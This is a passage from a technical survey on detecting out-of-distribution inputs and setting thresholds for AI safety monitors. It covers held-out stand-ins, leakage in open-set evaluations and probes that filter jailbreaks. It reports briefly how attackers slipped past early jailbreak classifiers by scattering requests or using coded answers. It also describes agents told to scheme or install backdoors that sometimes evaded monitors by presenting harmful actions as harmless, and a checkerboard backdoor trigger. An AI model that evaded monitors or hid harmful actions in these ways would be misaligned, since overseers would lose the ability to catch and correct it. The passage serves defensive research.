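| KNN | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| VRA | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| PLF | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Held-out classes helped PLF most, though on one ImageNet network they won three tests, not the five the paper's text reports. Some of the other wins were too small to matter, such as KNN's six on CIFAR-10, which were all by less than 0.1 percentage points. The difference was much larger for PLF on a CIFAR-100 classifier, where its AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 79% after tuning on held-out classes but 52%, barely better than guessing, after tuning on noise. PLF has seven settings, so it can fit peculiarities of noise that other OOD inputs lack. But no stand-in won everywhere, since noise was the best choice for ASH in all five tests on another network.

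Tuning on held-out classes was roughly as good as tuning on the OOD images that OpenOOD supplies. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, tuning on held-out classes gave a slightly higher average AUROC on near-OOD images for four of the five detectors, but a lower one on far-OOD images for all five, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. The comparison favours OpenOOD's tuning images because they come from one of the far-OOD test sets, a form of leakage that the next section discusses.

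The method requires a lot of retraining: 50 networks for CIFAR-10, 30 for each of the two networks tested on the full ImageNet, and 12 for the one tested on a 200-class version. Mondal and colleagues report that each experiment took about half an hour on a workstation, but say that retraining could be an obstacle for large language models. Nobody is likely to retrain a leading model 30 times, leaving out different subjects each time. A small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input is easy to retrain, but the held-out subject is then new only to the classifier, because the language model has already learned about it.

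The procedure also doesn't produce a threshold. It maximises AUROC, which can be high even when detection at a 1% false-alarm rate is poor. An operator with a fixed review budget could tune for the detection rate at that budget instead. They would then have to set the threshold from the original network's scores on fresh ordinary inputs, because the retrained networks' scores may be on a different scale.

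### Are held-out cases harder than real ones?

Mondal and colleagues argue that images from held-out classes are hard examples because they come from the same dataset as the ordinary images and so should lie close to them. A detector that recognises the held-out images should therefore also recognise anything further away.

This is plausible for a new and clearly different category. Suppose the operator of the example agent removes all database commands from the log and rebuilds the score from the remaining actions. Ordinary scores again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If the held-out commands have the same spread and a mean of 3, the system catches 75% of them. Later the agent starts to mine cryptocurrency, which is unlike anything in the log. If these actions average 5, the system catches 99.6% of them, so 75% was a safe estimate. The image tests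 show a similar pattern. PLF, tuned on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, had an AUROC of 94% on handwritten digits but only 86% on the more similar photographs of CIFAR-100.

The premise fails against an adversary who imitates ordinary inputs. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to send customer records to an outside address in an email that looks like the weekly sales report. If such emails average 0.5, the system catches about 3% of them, far below the 75% or more that an operator might have expected. Database commands differ from file edits because nobody tried to make them look alike, whereas attackers try to make their inputs look ordinary and can keep changing an attack until it gets through.

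Unknown cases can also be hard to detect even when no adversary is involved. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested a classifier on bird species missing from its training data. A confidence threshold let through 16% of the unknown birds overall, but 44% of those for which the classifier was at least 90% confident. An average over random held-out classes can hide a group like this, so an operator should also check the detection rate for the worst class.

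A better model may not be better at catching unknown cases. When Chen and colleagues replaced the network behind a classifier of aircraft types with a stronger one, the share of known aircraft that it accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%, but the miss rate on unknown aircraft that received high confidence also rose, from 48% to 87%. Their own method, which checks whether an image resembles other examples of its predicted class, reduced that miss rate to 7% but deferred on 70% of the known aircraft.

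### Collected and generated outliers

An operator can collect more data instead of holding some back. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, the classifier trains on its usual labelled data and on a large set of unrelated inputs, for which it learns to give low-confidence predictions. This training is intended to lower its confidence on other unfamiliar inputs too.

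Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, object that the collected outliers may not match what arrives in deployment, and that someone has to remove any ordinary inputs from them. In their experiments, a few matching outliers mixed into unlabelled ordinary data helped detection far more than a pure set of mismatched ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector based on a CIFAR-100 classifier's confidence missed 85% of photographs of house numbers. Outlier exposure with a collection of random images reduced this to 46%. Training with an unlabelled mixture of 10% house numbers and 90% ordinary images reduced it to 1.6%.

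Other methods generate outliers in the network's feature space, the space of its internal representations. They estimate the region that each class occupies and sample points just outside it. This produces difficult examples without the need to collect outliers. But the network may place an unseen case in the middle of a known class's region, as can happen with the unknown birds and aircraft, and points sampled outside that region do not represent the case.

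### Learning from unlabelled traffic

A deployed system's own traffic may already contain some of the dangerous cases, although nobody has marked them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues treat this traffic as a mixture in which a share π of the inputs are outliers and the rest are ordinary. Their method, WOODS, trains a detector to accept as little of the traffic as possible, while deferring on at most a share α of known ordinary inputs and keeping the classifier accurate. If the false-alarm rate is exactly α and the miss rate is m, the share of traffic that the detector accepts is

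(1 − π) × (1 − α) + π × m.

Only m can change, so accepting less of the traffic means missing fewer outliers. No one has to label them.

This works well when outliers are common. If π is 10% and α is 5%, the accepted share is 95.5% when the detector misses every outlier and 85.5% when it misses none. For the example agent, with one dangerous action in 10,000 and a 1% budget, these shares are 99.00% and 98.99%. The agent takes 100 days to log a million actions, and even in a log that size, random variation in the number of false alarms is about as large as the difference between the two shares. Accordingly, the error bound that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove contains the factor 1/π.

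WOODS also depends on the outliers in the traffic resembling the later ones. It missed 0.5% of house numbers when house numbers made up a tenth of the traffic, but 72% when random images took their place. In both cases, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used some known outliers from the traffic for validation, which an operator would not have.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, pick out likely outliers and then train a detector on them. For each input in the traffic, they calculate the gradient, the change that training on it would make to the network. They subtract the average gradient of the ordinary data and find the direction in which the traffic's gradients vary most. Inputs whose gradients lie far out in this direction become candidate outliers. They typically set the cut-off so that 95% of ordinary inputs fall below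 it. On CIFAR-100, this method had an average miss rate of 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the best version of WOODS.

The filter also depends on π. If a tenth of the traffic is outliers and all of them pass the cut-off, they make up about 69% of the candidates. If one input in 10,000 is an outlier, outliers make up 0.2% of the candidates, and the second step trains a detector to recognise slightly unusual ordinary inputs. Two later methods, *LoD* (2025) and *Medix* (2025), start from the same mixture model.

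*Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Deng and Zheng, 2023) estimates a detector's performance on unlabelled traffic from the distance between two peaks in its scores, one for ordinary inputs and one for outliers. It converts the distance into a predicted AUROC with a formula fitted to 150 datasets of stand-ins. The simpler versions of the method are less accurate when one group is much larger than the other or when the two overlap. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, there may be no visible second peak.

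Some detectors keep learning while in use by adding the most suspicious inputs from each batch to a list of known outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that this can fill the list with ordinary inputs. A batch without outliers still has a most suspicious input, so an ordinary one joins the list. Similar ordinary inputs then look more suspicious, and more of them join. Suppose a share ρ of the list is wrong and the next addition is wrong with probability a + bρ, where a is the probability of error when the list is entirely correct. If b is below 1, the share settles at a/(1 − b). Balachandran measured b at about 0.95, so even if a is only 2%, the list ends up 40% wrong. When outliers made up 1% of the stream and came in bursts, updating the list harmed detection in all 96 settings tested, and the lists were typically more than 90% ordinary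 inputs. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference set prevented the collapse, but the updated list still did not improve detection.

Balachandran also proves a limit that no use of unlabelled traffic can avoid. Suppose inputs that resemble the strangest 1% of the log suddenly make up about 6% of the traffic. Perhaps legitimate users have changed their habits, or perhaps an attacker is sending 5% of all inputs and has made them look like the strangest ordinary ones. The traffic is identical in both cases. To keep false alarms within 1% in the first case, the system can defer on only about a sixth of these inputs, so in the second case it catches at most 17% of the attack. In general, the highest possible detection rate is

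α/(π + α × (1 − π)).

If an attack makes up one input in 10,000, this limit is 99%, so the theorem mainly constrains the detection of large attacks.

### Stand-ins written by language models

People can often describe harmful requests and agent misbehaviour before they have any examples, and a language model can write examples to fit the description. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this to protect Anthropic's models against jailbreaks. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as buying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind. They then had these translated, paraphrased and disguised with known jailbreak techniques, and trained classifiers on the results and a pool of harmless text.

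In an automated evaluation, the system with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic. An earlier, much stricter version faced human attackers who could adapt to it, which is a test closer to the real problem. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and extracted some harmful information, but none found a jailbreak that worked across most of the target questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers a later version of the system, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers further.

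*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether synthetic training data prepares a detector for real text. The researchers trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o to recognise situations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as a medical emergency, then tested them mostly on real text, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. The probes' average AUROC was above 91% in the workshop version of the paper. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the best probe caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model tested as a monitor caught about 55%. These figures may overstate performance in deployment, because the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. Further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the test settings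 improved the probes, but half of those examples were high-stakes cases of the kind that an operator would lack.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, studied monitors for scheming, in which an AI agent deceives people while pursuing its own goals. Language models wrote 2,000 records of agents at work, half of which included scheming. The researchers used these records to choose among 45 monitors, each pairing a language model with a prompt that asks for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 records of agents that had worked in real software environments. Some of these agents had secret instructions to do harm, such as installing a backdoor.

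The best monitors had an average detection rate of 85% to 87% across false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. A monitor chosen and refined on records from the test environments reached 81%, so synthetic data was no worse for choosing and refining monitors. Monitors that did better on synthetic records also tended to do better in the test, so these records are useful for choosing between monitors. But refining a good prompt further on synthetic data mostly didn't improve the monitor's test results, and sometimes made them worse. The average also includes high false-alarm rates, since 20% would mean 2,000 reviews a day for the example agent.

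Storf and colleagues' test cases were also stand-ins, because the agents had been instructed to scheme. The test included only the harmful tasks that the agents completed, about half of those assigned. An agent that schemes without being told to might choose subtler actions. It might, for example, openly describe a harmful action but present it as harmless, which sometimes allowed the tested agents to escape detection.

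*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines collected and synthetic cases in a benchmark of 1,000 actions in which computer-using agents departed from what the user wanted. Some occurred when agents ran into attacks. To get more examples of accidental harm, the researchers had agents carry out unwanted steps, such as deleting a file, and inserted these into records of normal work. With the best of four underlying models, the paper's detector caught 77% of the 1,000 actions at a false-alarm rate of about 7%. That result pools the collected and synthetic cases, so the detector may catch a smaller share of real accidents.

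Synthetic cases tend to be easier than real ones because of how people produce them. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) used prompts that told the model to avoid grey areas when it invented scenarios of harmful and harmless requests. Safety filters remove other cases. For *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, the developers asked a commercial model for example requests about self-harm, and its content filter blocked about 90% of their attempts. They instead assembled sentences from lists of verbs, targets and contexts. These sentences are less varied than what people write.

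Checks on the quality of stand-ins can have the same effect. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared real harmful posts with versions rewritten by a language model, and found no significant difference in how other models responded to them. But the comparison covered only the 184 of 200 rewrites that an automatic moderation tool still flagged as harmful, so it left out any harmful rewrites the tool missed. If a monitor tends to miss the same cases as the filter, it will look better on the filtered data than it is. Storf and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their filter the secret plan behind each record. The filter then only had to check that the agent had followed the plan, while the monitor had to detect the scheming from the agent's actions.

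## Leakage in open-set evaluation

To measure a miss rate, researchers need examples of cases that the detector does not know. They usually take classes or datasets that they already have and treat them as unseen. In an open-set evaluation, the detector receives known classes mixed with these "unknown" ones, and the researchers count how many of each it defers on. The result is a fair guide to new cases only if nothing about the unknowns influenced the detector beforehand. An evaluation can go wrong in several ways:

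- *Tuning on the test unknowns.* Researchers choose settings or a threshold using the inputs that the detector will have to catch, or others of the same kind.
- *Selecting checkpoints on them.* Training produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and researchers keep the one that does best on the test unknowns.
- *Unknown classes in training.* The model has already met the "unknown" classes, often in pretraining, the general training on a large collection that comes before training for a particular task.
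- *Known classes among the unknowns.* An image in the "unknown" set shows something that the model has learned to recognise.
- *Duplicates.* Copies of the same example appear on both sides of a split.
- *Dataset style.* Known and unknown inputs come from different collections, and the detector tells the collections apart by format, image quality or wording.

Most of these leaks make a detector look better than it is. Examples of known classes mixed in with the unknown ones usually make it look worse, and duplicates can have either effect.

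### Tuning on the test unknowns

Liang and colleagues' 2017 detector, ODIN, has two settings besides its threshold. One is a temperature, which divides the network's outputs before the softmax. The other is the size of a small change ODIN makes to each image to raise the network's confidence, which usually rises more for ordinary images than for OOD ones. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues tried combinations of 10 temperatures and 21 sizes on 1,000 of its images, kept the combination with the lowest miss rate, and tested ODIN on the remaining images.

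The 1,000 tuning images were not reused in the test, so ODIN could not benefit from having seen those particular images. But its settings suited the kind of unknown images used in the test, an advantage that an operator would not have. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. That may be true of ODIN, but Mondal and colleagues later found that tuning data can change the ranking of detectors, which suggests that it isn't true in general.

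Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argued that a test with one ordinary dataset and one outlier dataset gives optimistic results. Their alternative, the OD-test, uses three datasets:

1. Train the detector on a source dataset of ordinary images.
2. Choose its threshold and other settings with the help of a second dataset, of outliers.
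3. Measure its accuracy on new source images and a third dataset, of different outliers, giving both groups equal weight.
4. Repeat for every choice of datasets and average the results.

The OD-test sets a detector's threshold on one set of outliers and measures its accuracy on another. One of the methods tested was a plain classifier that learns to distinguish the source dataset from a second dataset. It can do well in a two-dataset test by learning what separates those two collections, and then fail on a third. Across more than 10,000 experiments, the accuracy of existing detectors approached that of guessing as the images became larger and more realistic. Because the threshold is carried over from different outliers, low accuracy can reflect a poor ranking of the inputs or just a misplaced threshold, and either would be a problem for an operator.

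Another response was to remove the hyperparameters that need tuning. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reported better results than existing methods on the OD-test, and at least comparable results on the conventional test, where those methods had been tuned on out-of-distribution samples.

Current practice avoids some of this leakage. OpenOOD takes its tuning images from one of its far-OOD test sets, so it repeats ODIN's leak for that set but not for the others. Many detectors avoid the checkpoint leak because they compute a score from a network that has finished training, so there is no checkpoint to select. That leak can return whenever researchers train the network themselves.

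### Known objects among the unknowns

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it is hard to find photographs that contain none of them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the usual "unknown" test sets. ImageNet classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places (scenes), 57.0% of those from Species (plants, animals and fungi), 25.6% of those from Textures, and only 2.5% of those from a set of plant photographs.

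Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the overlap is incidental, as when a photograph of the sky includes a plane. Comparing class names can reveal the first kind of overlap but not the second.

Suppose a share κ of the supposed unknowns are really known. If the detector has a false-alarm rate α and a true miss rate m, the measured miss rate is about

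κ × (1 − α) + (1 − κ) × m.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfect detector would therefore appear to miss 56.5% of Places. A weaker detector that overlooked half of the known objects would defer on those images and appear to miss only about 28%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found real examples of a weaker network scoring better in this way. In one, a strong network confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, which counted as a miss, while a weaker network overlooked the pole and its low confidence was scored as correct.

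Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the strong network's measured miss rate by 25.6 percentage points when the score was the network's confidence, and by 33.2 points when the score was based on distance from the known classes. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the distance-based score's advantage. Including harmless prompts in a set of "attacks" would distort a test of a jailbreak detector in the same way.

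Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that people have to check such images by hand, because an automatic filter would need to solve the same problem as the detectors being tested. They inspected all 5,879 images in their own set, NINCO, which covers 64 classes. The set is still difficult for detectors, and even the one with the lowest average miss rate missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

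Newer work often includes hand-checked sets. For instance, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated set of 31,807 images. But the older sets are still used alongside them.

### Unknown classes in training

The outliers collected for outlier exposure may resemble the outliers in the test set. Wang and colleagues found that the method did almost perfectly on standard small-image tests but struggled on larger ones. They attribute much of its success to overlap between the training and test outliers, which they measured by distance in the network's feature space. If they are right, the small-image results mainly show that the training outliers resembled the test outliers.

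Pretraining is harder to control because few researchers can repeat it. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared several pretrained networks and found that CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web, separated known from unknown classes best. CLIP's training data probably included many of the unknown classes, even though they were left out of the classifier's training.

That doesn't prove that exposure explains the result. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, helped more with unknown classes that also occur in it, and found no substantial difference. A network trained on ImageNet-21K can label fur seals correctly 92% of the time, yet the detector that missed 98% of them used a network with the same pretraining. Pretraining may help mostly by producing better features in general. An evaluation can avoid the question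 by using networks trained only on the known classes, but the result may then be a poor guide to the pretrained models that operators use.

### A worked example: identifying cattle

BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026), in *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, found several leaks in their own work. A cow's muzzle has a ridge pattern that works like a fingerprint. Their system compares a muzzle photograph with records of enrolled animals. It names the best match if the two are similar enough, and otherwise reports an unknown animal.

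The paper's terms differ from those used so far. Its false-accept rate is a miss rate, the share of photographs of unenrolled animals that the system accepts. Its detection rate is the share of photographs of enrolled animals that the system both accepts and names correctly.

An early version of the evaluation gave a detection rate of 23.8%, plus or minus 20.9 points, at a false-accept rate of one in a thousand. BC and colleagues blame three defects:

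- They divided the animals into known and unknown groups again after training the model, without retraining it. The model had therefore trained on some of the "unknown" animals.
- They selected checkpoints by the detection rate on the same photographs that they used for the final result.
- The threshold depended on only one or two photographs, so a single duplicate could determine it. The database contained 19 duplicate identities, where the same animal appeared under two folder names.

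The last defect is a leak that can lower a score. Suppose one copy of an animal is enrolled and the other counts as unknown. The system correctly finds a near-perfect match, but the evaluation records a false accept. The final version of the test has roughly 1,400 photographs of unknown animals (75 animals with about 19 photographs each), so a false-accept rate of one in a thousand allows only one or two mistakes. Excluding the duplicate's photographs requires a threshold so high that the system also rejects most enrolled animals. This happens only when the random division separates the two copies, which may be why the results varied so much.

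For the corrected version, BC and colleagues removed the duplicates and then divided the remaining 249 animals into three groups:

| Group | Animals | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 124 | Training, enrolment and testing, with different photographs for each |
| Validation-unknown | 50 | Selecting checkpoints and setting the threshold |
| Test-unknown | 75 | The final result only |

They repeated this with five random divisions and trained a new model for each. At a false-accept rate of one in a thousand, the detection rate was now 93.6% with their own network and 96.1% with MegaDescriptor-L, a model pretrained on wildlife images. They attribute all of the earlier failure to the protocol, but they fixed its defects together, so each defect's contribution is unknown.

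Even these figures rely on an oracle threshold, one chosen with knowledge of the test unknowns. BC and colleagues also set a threshold on the validation-unknown animals, aiming for a false-accept rate of 1%, and applied it unchanged to the test. Their own network accepted 1.03% of the unknown photographs, close to the target. MegaDescriptor-L had the better ranking but a less reliable threshold, accepting 2.44%.

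One possible reason is that the same 50 validation animals were used to select the checkpoint and to set the threshold. Selecting a checkpoint that handles those animals well makes them look easier to reject than new ones, so the threshold ends up too lenient. Chance may also have contributed, since a 1% rate on the validation animals is about nine photographs, perhaps of only one or two animals. All the photographs came from one herd, with one camera, in one period, and BC and colleagues did not check whether the system also relied on backgrounds or other traces of a photography session.

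### When the dataset reveals the label

Image datasets often differ in style as well as content. Wang and colleagues point out that when an ImageNet classifier is tested on photographs from Places, the categories and the style change together, so a detector may be responding to either. They propose testing the two changes separately, using new categories from the wider ImageNet collection for one and altered images of familiar categories for the other.

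The same problem arises with text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some contain jailbreaks, harmful requests or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Others contain harmless requests or business emails. Most of the datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset each one came from.

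Fomin trained probes on the internal activations of language models and evaluated them in two ways, using prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. For the second method, Fomin merged two datasets because they shared a system prompt and a type of attack.

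For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 99.6% under cross-validation and 91.2% with whole datasets withheld. A conventional held-out test set gave 99.7%, because its prompts came from the same sources as the training data. Across four models, the reported gaps ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. However, the two AUROCs listed for the smallest model, 99.8% and 82.9%, differ by 16.9 points.

The effect on a fixed threshold can be larger. The probe's false-alarm rate on held-out Enron emails, all of them harmless, was 0.8% when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when Fomin withheld the whole collection. The two rates come from different samples of the emails, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The best threshold also varied between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

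Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using sparse features, which separate the model's activations into more interpretable parts, compared with 5.6% for guessing. With the raw activations, which the main probe used, it was right 89.1% of the time.

The probe may not have relied on the source, even if the source can be identified. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, the AUROC barely changed, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset reduced accuracy on withheld datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about the source and information about attacks seem to overlap, which makes it hard to discard one and keep the other. None of the seven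 remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The AUROC for withheld datasets pools scores from many probes, so differences in scale between probes may account for part of the drop. Other flaws make the gap look too small. In the comparison between models, Fomin chose which layer of each network to read by its accuracy on the withheld datasets, so the test data influenced the choice. Also, 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in other datasets. These copies stay in the training data when a dataset is withheld, although Fomin says that withholding it eliminates the leak. Removing them would probably widen the gap, as Fomin acknowledges.

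Withholding one dataset may still leave similar ones in the training data. The benchmark has two sets of direct harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin withheld one set at a time, but only 44.6% when he withheld both. The second figure is closer to the catch rate an operator should expect for a completely new kind of request.

### Choosing the threshold before the test

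Leakage can also come from ordinary data. *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022) studies chatbots that sort requests by intent, such as checking a balance, and reject those that fit no known intent. Researchers commonly used the same validation examples to tune the classifier and set the rejection threshold.

On CLINC, a collection with 150 intents, one score measured a request's similarity to the closest validation example. With the usual procedure, this score's accuracy was 97.0% on the validation data but 52.3% on the test data, even though its test AUROC was 97.4%. Reserving a third of the ordinary validation examples only for setting the threshold raised test accuracy to 91.8% and left the AUROC unchanged. The same change raised accuracy on a set of banking requests from 36.3% to 83.6%. The classifier's confidence was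 much less sensitive to the procedure, and its accuracy on CLINC rose only from 90.1% to 90.9%.

Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had overfitted to the validation examples. For the similarity score, a simpler explanation is probably that each validation example was its own closest match. The example operator would make the same mistake if they scored each logged action by its distance to the nearest logged action without excluding the action itself. Every action would score zero, the threshold would be zero, and the system would defer on every new action that was not an exact copy of a logged one.

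The repair leaves another leak open. Both procedures also used out-of-scope requests to choose the threshold, and these came from the same collections as the test unknowns. In 2024, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, proposed a measure that requires different unknowns for the two purposes. It starts from open-set accuracy, which for a threshold t is

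OSA(t) = w × C(t) + (1 − w) × D(t).

C(t) is the share of known inputs that the system answers correctly, D(t) is the detection rate on unknowns, and w is the weight given to known inputs, usually their share of the test. Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA) is the value of this measure when the threshold comes from elsewhere:

1. Collect known validation inputs and a set of surrogate unknowns.
2. Find the threshold with the highest open-set accuracy on them.
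3. Apply that threshold unchanged to new known inputs and different unknowns.

An oracle chooses the best threshold for the test data, so its accuracy can't be lower than that of any other threshold. Suppose known inputs have scores with a mean of 0, surrogate unknowns have a mean of 3, test unknowns have a mean of 2, and every group has a standard deviation of 1. If w is 50% and the system answers known inputs correctly whenever it doesn't defer, the best threshold for the known inputs and surrogates is 1.5.

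| Threshold | Known inputs answered | Unknowns caught | Open-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, 1.5 | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| Oracle, 1.0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The operational accuracy is only three points below the oracle's, but the system's detection rate for unknowns is 15 points lower. An operator who cares about misses should therefore look at the two rates separately. The weight w matters too, because a system that never defers could score 99.99% if w were the share of ordinary actions in the example agent's work. Cruz and colleagues allow other weights, and an operator could choose one that reflects how harmful a miss would be.

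The experiments used ImageNet classifiers and five scores, including the paper's own, PostMax. PostMax divides the network's largest output by the magnitude of its internal features and converts the result into a probability with a generalised Pareto distribution. With difficult surrogate unknowns, PostMax had the highest OOSA on all seven test sets for both networks, ranging from 73% to 86%.

The result changed when Cruz and colleagues set the threshold with easier surrogates and tested on the difficult set. For one network, PostMax still ranked the inputs better than plain confidence (AUROC of 77% versus 73%), but its OOSA was lower (63.4% versus 67.3%). Part of this loss may have come from the change in proportions, from equal numbers of known and unknown images in the validation data to about five unknown images for each known one in the test. Either way, an engineer who relied on AUROC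 would have chosen the score that did worse at the threshold in use.

OOSA does not prevent the other leaks. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected both surrogate sets and found known objects in 42% of the images in the difficult set and 53% of those in the easy one.

### What may touch which split

An evaluation that avoids these leaks proceeds in a fixed order:

1. Remove duplicates before splitting the data. Keep all examples of an unknown animal, dataset or family of attacks in the same split.
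2. Check by hand that the test unknowns contain no known classes, and that known and unknown inputs do not differ in some irrelevant way, such as format.
3. Record what the pretrained parts of the system may have seen. If they may have met an "unknown" class, describe it as new only to the parts trained later.
4. Retrain the model whenever the division into known and unknown changes.
5. Fix the model, the score and the threshold, and only then run the test.
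6. Report the false-alarm rate and the detection rate at that threshold, with a separate detection rate for each unknown class or dataset. Label any oracle result as a comparison.

The table lists what each split may influence. An operator who sets the threshold from ordinary data alone can leave out the threshold surrogates.

| Split | Permitted use | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training data | Fitting the model and the score | No role in setting the threshold |
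| Ordinary tuning data | Choosing checkpoints and settings | No role in setting the threshold |
| Calibration set | Setting the threshold | No role in any earlier choice |
| Tuning unknowns | Choosing checkpoints and settings | Different in kind from the test unknowns |
| Threshold surrogates | Helping to set the threshold, as in OOSA | Separate from the tuning unknowns and different in kind from the test unknowns |
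| Ordinary test data | Measuring the false-alarm rate | No role in any choice |
| Test unknowns | Measuring the detection rate | No role in any choice |

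## Refusal thresholds for language models

Laboratories train language models to decline harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around that training. Many operators therefore run a filter alongside the model, with a refusal threshold that they can change without retraining the model.

### From a score to a refusal

A filter may score the request, the answer, or both together while the model is still writing. Anthropic's first classifiers scored requests and answers separately. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attackers got past them by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model answer in coded language, so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Scoring the answer in the context of the request roughly halved the rate at which hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities.

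A filter that runs while a model writes produces a new score at every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each passage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering one, a conversation with 1,000 passages has about a 1% chance of a false alarm.

Averaging a probe's score over the whole text reduces false alarms but can hide an attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report both false alarms and missed attacks in probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set the thresholds on short inputs, then also tested them on very long ones, many containing whole code repositories. A probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in long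 inputs. Another, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens, flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. The probe they selected averages the score over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long inputs.

### Known attacks or ordinary behaviour

Most filters learn from examples of harmful and harmless conversations, then score new conversations by how closely they resemble the harmful ones. These filters may miss an attack unlike anything in their training data, which is why some evaluations withhold whole datasets from training. The alternative is to fit a detector only to ordinary behaviour and flag whatever departs from it. This needs no examples of attacks, but the detector will also flag behaviour that is unusual but harmless. With either method, the operator can set the threshold using only the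 scores of ordinary conversations.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, an ambitious version of the second approach, aims to flag outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, even if they look normal. An image classifier may label a picture "aeroplane" because it contains wings, or because someone trained the classifier to give that label whenever a small checkerboard appears. The hidden response to the checkerboard is called a backdoor. The label is the same in both cases, so a detector has to examine the model's internal workings to tell them apart.

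In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both. The best detector, which also used the unlabelled test data, had an average AUROC of 94% on Mistral 7B and 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors fitted only to trusted data did somewhat worse, and none worked across all models and tasks. Detectors mostly did better on an earlier version of the test that used only two names, probably because they could recognise the name.

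*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that progress depends mainly on better ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid having to divide it at all:

1. Collect a small set of examples on which the model is known to work normally.
2. Make many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights.
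3. For each copy, measure the loss (how badly it predicts the expected output) on every trusted example.
4. Do the same for the new input, treating the original model's own output as the expected one.
5. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input and the trusted examples rise and fall together. Defer if the average correlation is low.

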